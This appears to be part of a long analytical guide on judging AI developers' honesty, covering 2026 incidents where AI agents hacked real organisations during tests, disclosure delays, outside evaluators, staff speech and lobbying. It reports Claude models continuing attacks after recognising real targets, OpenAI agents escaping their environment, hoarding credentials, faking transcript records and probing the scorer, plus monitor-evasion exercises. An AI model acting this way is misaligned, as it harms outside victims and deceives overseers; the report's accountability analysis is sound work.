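Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day the company had found six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, tried to notify the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

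The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Irregular, it did. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

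None of the organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer, so its disclosure is good evidence of candour. It is weaker evidence of competence, because the earliest of the three cases dated from April and the company started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's agents were in the news.

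On 10 August, a group led by Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who is also behind a bill to pause AI development, sent Anthropic a list of questions. The letter, which Casar's office published, also called for hearings and a full investigation. Anthropic replied on 24 August, blaming Claude's hacking on a misconfigured test. It later withdrew part of that account.

Casar (2026) replied that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of the questions. It hadn't released the logs or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

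A week later, on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic's first search had missed the case. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

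Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to investigate after it had announced a result, and for publishing a finding that made its earlier one look careless. But its letter to Congress counts against its candour. A company under investigation has good reason to prefer to blame a badly set-up test, because a test is much easier to fix than a model's behaviour.

Anthropic promised closer monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on outside testing companies, and agreed to work with METR on an independent review. The fourth case happened before the other three, so it doesn't show that these changes failed.

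### How long people waited

Google and Meta have had incidents too. Google confirmed in September that breaches had happened in May, but only after a newspaper asked about them. Meta disclosed in August that one of its Muse models had broken into another company's systems during a test. In Australia, an AI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until 10 September.

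| Incident | When it happened | Who heard, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; the public, 21 July | 9 and 10 days from the start of the attack |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| First three cases (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | The organisations Anthropic could reach, from 27 July; the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
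| Fourth case (Anthropic) | January | The public, 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Google's breaches | May | The public, in September | About 4 months |

Each delay combines the time the company took to notice the incident, which mainly tests its competence, and the time it then took to tell people, which tests its candour. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the delay came before the company noticed. OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the attack began, and told Hugging Face a day later. Anthropic took about three months to notice its April case, then contacted the organisations within four days.

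The 84 days in the Medicare case would be worrying either way. If the developer noticed in June, it withheld information a government needed to protect its citizens, and if it noticed in September, its monitoring had failed all summer. Google's case raises a different concern because a journalist had to ask before Google disclosed the incident publicly. Google may have told the organisations privately before then, but the public had no way of knowing. Developers could make these cases easier to judge by always publishing the date an employee or monitoring system first flagged the problem.

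### Misaligned models or poor containment?

Anthropic described its first three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) This description has some merit, because better containment would have prevented those break-ins and the one at Hugging Face, and Claude had good reason at first to think everything it found was part of an exercise.

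But containment can't explain what a model does after it has evidence that its target is real, and on that the models differed.

| Model | How it responded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Stopped, though only after breaking in |
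| OpenAI's agents | Mostly continued, even though they recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task; a few refused |

Opus 4.7's behavior is probably the best argument against Anthropic's original explanation, because a misconfigured test doesn't excuse it. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is a poor reason to keep attacking it. SecurityWeek reported that by September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness.

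Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but acknowledged that three separate incidents weren't a controlled experiment. The models faced different tasks and found different clues, so their order in the table could easily be a coincidence.

OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of misalignment because its agents broke out of their environment, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open. Many of OpenAI's agents also knew they were doing something wrong. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

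Training had rewarded similar behaviour, as one would expect from the argument about loss of control. In one task, an agent found a way to copy the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and was rewarded for it. OpenAI also found that impossible tasks made the problem worse. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

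Some agents went on to collect credentials and access because these might be useful to the group later, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about power. They risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the investigators found little sign that the agents were pursuing anything beyond a passing score. The agents' attempts at concealment were aimed at the automated scorer, not at people, and after Hugging Face cut off their access, some waited for it to come back. The attack is good evidence for the early stages of the argument about loss of control, but not that a system would set out to disempower humanity.

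Wijk and colleagues differ from OpenAI on two points, the first of which is the agents' motive. OpenAI mostly describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their reading fits the evidence better, since many agents already had the answers or were confident that their tasks were impossible. It is also slightly more worrying, because an agent that studies how it is scored is harder to test than one that looks up answers.

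The other disagreement is about whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained actions or results the agents had faked. The fakes were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes. Outsiders need to know who is right, because nearly every account of the attack depends on those records.

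The investigators also disclosed weaknesses in their own work. They had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

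### Why the most open company can look the worst

Anthropic has now reported four incidents, more than in any other case described here, partly because it searched so many records. A company that never looks can truthfully say it knows of no incidents, and one that looks but doesn't report what it finds may appear just as safe.

Suppose two developers each had ten incidents last year. One searched thoroughly, found eight and published them all, while the other barely looked, found one and published it. A reader who counts disclosures will conclude that the first developer is eight times as dangerous, even though they differed only in how hard they searched.

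To correct for this, a reader can divide the number of incidents found by the share the search was likely to catch. Outside reviewers could estimate that share by planting artificial incidents in a company's records. If Anthropic's first search had caught 15 of 20 planted cases, or 75 per cent, the estimate would have been 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 incidents, the number it now reports. An estimate from so few cases would be rough, but readers would have known from it that the first count might be incomplete.

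The number of runs reviewed also helps, provided that the company leaves out those in which nothing could have gone wrong, since it could make itself look safer by adding them. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. If it divided its four incidents by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search, the rate would be less than 1 in 100 million. But the first review concentrated on tests where Claude might have reached the internet, and the wider search probably included a lot of harmless work.

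Counting incidents can also hide their size. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is one incident, but about 700 agents took part. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs. A fair comparison needs the number of incidents, the number of agents involved and the harm they did.

Who found an incident matters as much as how many incidents there were. Ideally, a company's routine monitoring catches the problem before anyone is hurt. The next best outcome is that the company finds an old incident its victims hadn't noticed and tells them, as Anthropic did. It is worse if the victim finds it first, as Hugging Face did, and worse still if the company confirms it only when a journalist calls. On this scale, Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI and Google, though none of the three caught its incidents in time.

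A developer that reports no incidents should get no credit for that unless it says how many runs it reviewed and how. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. A company that reports none is therefore more likely to have not looked, or not told anyone, than to have had no incidents.

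Harsh reactions to disclosure could make companies less willing to report incidents. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Critics can reduce the problem by criticizing a company for late or misleading disclosures and for faults it already knew about, rather than for the number of incidents it reports.

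Openness can also put pressure on rivals. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Casar then asked Anthropic to commit to a technical report comparable in depth to OpenAI's and to name a date.

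## Checking what outsiders and staff can verify

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from records that the developers keep and search themselves. A good source needs access to those records and enough independence that the company can't block its findings or punish it for them. Few sources have much of both, because the company usually decides who gets access.

The table ranks six kinds of source, strongest first, by how much weight they deserve on questions about what happens inside a company.

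| Source | Access | Independence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff, with exceptions | Depends on who chooses them, pays them and controls publication | Whether the company's account matches its records | That anything they had no time to examine is safe |
| Current and former staff | Deep, but limited to their own work | Higher after they leave, though they may still own shares | Specific events they saw | How likely a catastrophe is |
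| Government institutes | Models, usually by agreement | Free of the company's money, but not of politics | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | How the company trains and uses its models |
| Testers before release | One model, for a short time | The company usually chooses them | That a safeguard fails | That it will always hold |
| Public scorecards | Published documents and survey answers | Fairly high | How much a company discloses compared with its rivals | Whether the disclosures are true |
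| Company reports | Everything | None | Facts that embarrass the company | That it left out nothing worse |

A company's own report deserves much more weight when it damages the company. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other awkward admissions, including a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent any of this. But Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a less willing company couldn't easily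 game.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers can catch problems a company missed or played down, but often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside testers "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

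Even a good test before release covers only part of the danger. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and copies of that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face about two weeks later. Hundreds of agents sharing a message board can behave differently from one agent in a test, so the attack doesn't show that METR made a mistake. A test before release can also come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company that built it.

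Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on AI companies for money, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a non-profit can't. They mostly rely on the companies' permission to test unreleased models. Unlike other testers, a government can also order a company to suspend a model. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, within days of its release, citing national security. But the same administration had punished Anthropic in February for refusing the Defense Department's terms, so a reader would want to see the technical evidence behind any official verdict on the company, favourable or not.

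### The AI Safety Index

The best-known public scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mainly on public documents and also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

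| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | No |
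| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− | F | No |

The marks for existential safety matter most for the argument about AGI. They cover a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. No company scored above D+. Companies also got only Ds and Fs in the previous edition, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers had found this "kind of jarring". The companies' main methods examine a model's internals or its written reasoning. This edition's reviewers questioned whether these methods would be enough, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

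Anthropic can therefore fairly claim that this panel rated it above its rivals, but it can't use the index to show that it is ready to build AGI, because the panel gave it a D+ on the most relevant test.

The overall grade can hide a low mark for existential safety. On the institute's scale, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is worth 3.3 and its D+ for existential safety is worth 1.3, so the two average 2.3, a C+. A company could raise its overall grade by publishing more documents without making any model easier to control.

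The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators of information sharing, and it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, though careful companies may also have more to say. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't respond. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including no evidence of a meaningful safety team, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from not responding.

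Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A reader who opposes such a ban may not want to reward a company for supporting it.

Published information is a particularly poor guide to practices that companies have good reasons to keep secret. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company with excellent security could score worse than one with weak security that publishes more about its policies.

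The experts' views also influence the grades. The seven include Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk's side against OpenAI, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic. All have relevant expertise, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the panel agreed or one severe marker lowered a score. The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the admission of embedded evaluators. The index is most useful for showing what a company has disclosed and whether it discloses more than it did six months earlier.

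### What embedded evaluators may see

Embedded evaluators are supposed to overcome a scorecard's main limitation by looking at what a company hasn't published. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking in negotiations for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a republished Reuters story. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could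 disclose whether it had made major redactions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms on which it had admitted six people from METR. It had given them company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

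METR is the only evaluator with these rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
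| Highest (METR) | Similar to a risk assessment employee's | Much the same as the middle level |

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. By that standard, an organisation at the lowest level isn't yet a fully independent evaluator, because Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

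Mowshowitz's complaint that this falls short of an employee's access is fair, because Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture even from METR. The architecture could matter a great deal, because if a new design reasoned more in internal numbers and less in readable text, monitors that read the text would catch less, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not realise it. Without customer data, METR also can't easily check how often people misuse Claude. Anthropic's own risk teams may not see everything either, and the company has good reasons to protect its customers' privacy. But it could let one or two evaluators inspect the architecture under stricter rules.

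The team's size is at least as serious a limit. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks have larger teams of examiners and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but a lack of findings on everything else shouldn't reassure anyone.

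Outsiders have made shorter visits to OpenAI. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. These exercises produce strong evidence because whether an attack gets past the monitor doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

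Like other outsiders, an embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can tell managers and the public but can't stop a training run.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why readers should separate a company's conclusion from its argument. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work. According to FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible", but said that several claims needed stronger analysis and experiments.

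In May, METR (2026) was harsher about the February risk report's section on automated AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

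Outsiders could hardly have made all these criticisms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests. METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

By November METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. They also show that an independent reviewer can agree the risk is low even when the company's case for that conclusion is weak. If the company reaches the right answer by a poor method, nobody should rely on that method for a more dangerous model.

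On 5 November the Associated Press reported that an "independent monitoring group" had found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The group was METR. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had given METR internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. This project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

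METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered the figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident, having changed its mind several times during the study. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two reasons METR might have overestimated the acceleration. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

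Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A journalist who interviewed only enthusiastic employees might have overstated how much faster the company was working.

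Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions of METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

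That argument is reasonable, since anyone who fears a race shouldn't want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But it only justifies keeping the details from competitors. Anthropic could let a second group of experts read the full version in confidence and say whether they agreed with METR. Redactions on this scale also aren't inevitable. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions it identified.

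### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive a dispute with Anthropic. It accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. These save it money, but it depends more on access to secret information, without which it couldn't do most of this work.

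Anthropic's other partner, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that also helps clients adopt Claude. Faculty may do careful work, but a harsh verdict could hurt Accenture's business. The contract should at least require Faculty to publish what Anthropic and Accenture pay each other.

A company can also influence a report without paying for it or changing its conclusion. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. Tone matters because most people will learn about a long technical report from its summary. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from retaliation.

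The most important change would be to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and an outside body could use it to appoint evaluators for fixed terms. A company could object to an individual evaluator over a conflict of interest, but it couldn't replace a team that had criticised it. An arbitrator with access to the full text could settle disputes over redactions within, say, two weeks, so that a company couldn't delay a warning until after the model's release.

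Evaluators would also need rules. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may be reluctant to embarrass it now, so a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they examined would help. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to compare practices. Applying the rule only to individuals would avoid most of that problem, because the same organisation could still send different people to several companies.

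In October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may be the most useful, because an employee can tell an evaluator where to look.

### What staff are free to say

Employees sometimes know about a problem months before an outsider could find it, but a company can penalise them financially for speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take them. The company said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

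Anthropic had used similar terms more narrowly, in some agreements that gave departing staff severance pay. Offering extra money for silence put people under much less pressure than threatening shares they had already earned, as OpenAI did. But Anthropic acknowledged its terms publicly only after Oliver Habryka raised the issue on LessWrong that summer. McCandlish then wrote that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

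The problem extends beyond those two companies. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Such agreements make an absence of complaints almost no evidence that a company is careful. If staff were free to speak, former employees might publicly criticise, say, 20 per cent of careful companies and 60 per cent of careless ones. A reader who began 50 per cent confident that a company was careful, and heard no criticism, would then become 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent, confident. If agreements reduced those rates to 2 and 5 per cent, the reader's confidence would rise only to about 51 per cent.

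Some employees now have more legal protection. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if those staff report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The rules may not cover an engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for safety risks, and they don't cover an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, federal securities law has also protected staff who report that it misled shareholders. This could cover reports of false safety claims in its prospectus, but probably not reports of an honestly disclosed plan that an employee considers reckless.

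Formal protection doesn't remove the fear of losing a career. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Former employees who speak publicly may not be representative of the staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are seriously alarmed. In a year, 20 of the alarmed employees and 90 of the others leave. If 10 of the alarmed leavers and 2 of the others speak publicly, 83 per cent of those speaking will be alarmed, compared with 10 per cent of the original staff. Those who remain are biased in the opposite direction, because alarmed people are more likely to leave or never apply, and the rest have salaries and shares that give them reasons to be optimistic.

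Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September shows both the strength and the limits of such evidence. He warned that AI could kill everyone, and he probably gave up money by leaving, which suggests he meant it. But his warning is mainly a judgement about the future, and colleagues who saw much of the same evidence decided to stay. One of them, Evan Hubinger, is also seriously worried about human extinction and still leads alignment work there. His freedom to voice that worry publicly counts in Anthropic's favour.

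Selection bias matters much less when a former employee describes a specific event. Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI had struggled for computing power could be true whether or not he was typical of the staff, and about half a dozen people gave Fortune a similar account. Anyone with the records could establish whether it was true. A claim with a date, a document or a second witness therefore deserves more weight than a prediction, even when the person making the prediction has sacrificed more.

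Letters from staff need similar care. When more than 700 OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, they had a share sale at stake and colleagues watching to see who signed. An outside organisation could better learn what a company's staff believe by surveying all of them anonymously every six months. It could ask whether they had seen the company break a safety rule, whether they felt able to report it, and whether they would release the newest model. The company would have to agree in advance to publish the results and the response rate.

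## Checking what developers ask governments to do

Evaluators and former staff can expose a careless developer, but only governments can make every developer stop. A company that builds AGI because it distrusts its rivals should want rules that bind them, and should accept the same rules for itself. A reader can judge a rule that a developer proposes by checking whether it would restrict that developer, whether someone else would enforce it, and how much of a burden it would impose. Bill texts and lobbying letters are better evidence than speeches, because a company can call for regulation in general while opposing every specific bill.

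### Three state laws

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI opposed the bill, writing to its author, Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that Congress should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI.

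In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency from his bill and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After he amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

OpenAI's preference for federal law would be more convincing if OpenAI had later supported an equally strong federal bill. Instead, Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Anthropic's request is awkward because punishing a company after the harm works for ordinary accidents but not for the kind of catastrophe Anthropic warns about, after which nobody could sue.

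California's next attempt, SB 53, required much less of developers. Large developers must publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that joined certain federal or European schemes as already complying. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous (thezvi reproduces his statement). The law binds Anthropic and the state enforces it, but it added little to what the company already published, so the main downside of supporting it was political.

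New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised an early version as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, although it applied only to large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version when the governor signed it that December. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei now lists it with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. That is fair for the final law but leaves out Clark's earlier criticism.

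### Overriding the states

Much of the lobbying since then has been about preemption, a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. Two months before the House vote, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic did better on this bill because it defended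 rules that would bind it, whereas OpenAI had sought an exemption. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. LawAI pointed out that preemption would have needed the votes of seven Democratic senators to pass as an ordinary bill. Supporters therefore had to offer some federal regulation in exchange, and by 2026 both companies were proposing terms.

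OpenAI published its framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified the preemption of state law in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds, or the bodies that would assess the models. If Congress enacted such a plan as written, states would lose their powers immediately, even though the federal protections would depend on institutions that did not yet exist.

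Anthropic released its own framework eight days later. It told Congress not to block state laws unless there was a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*), a condition that became important in October.

Meanwhile, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had negotiated a compromise. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. Their Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years instead of ten, according to Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. They also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

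### Money in elections

The largest political committee in this dispute is Leading the Future, which favours one national standard over separate state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

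The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations are better evidence of Greg Brockman's priorities than of OpenAI's policy. But he also co-wrote OpenAI's November essay asking for limits on superintelligence. Someone can want strong industry-wide limits and still oppose a patchwork of state laws, but it is harder to explain why they would finance a campaign against the legislator who wrote one of the country's few AI safety laws.

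In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and a linked committee backed Bores. The donation is about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so it was a small sacrifice, but it helped to elect people who might regulate the company.

Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million before the midterm elections, according to a journalist's post that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

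Companies must also disclose how much they spend lobbying the federal government. In 2024, Meta reported more than $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Companies must list the subjects and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took, so a reader learns more from a letter or a draft bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own bill. In June Amodei had written that AI needed an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release.

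Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could make that request.

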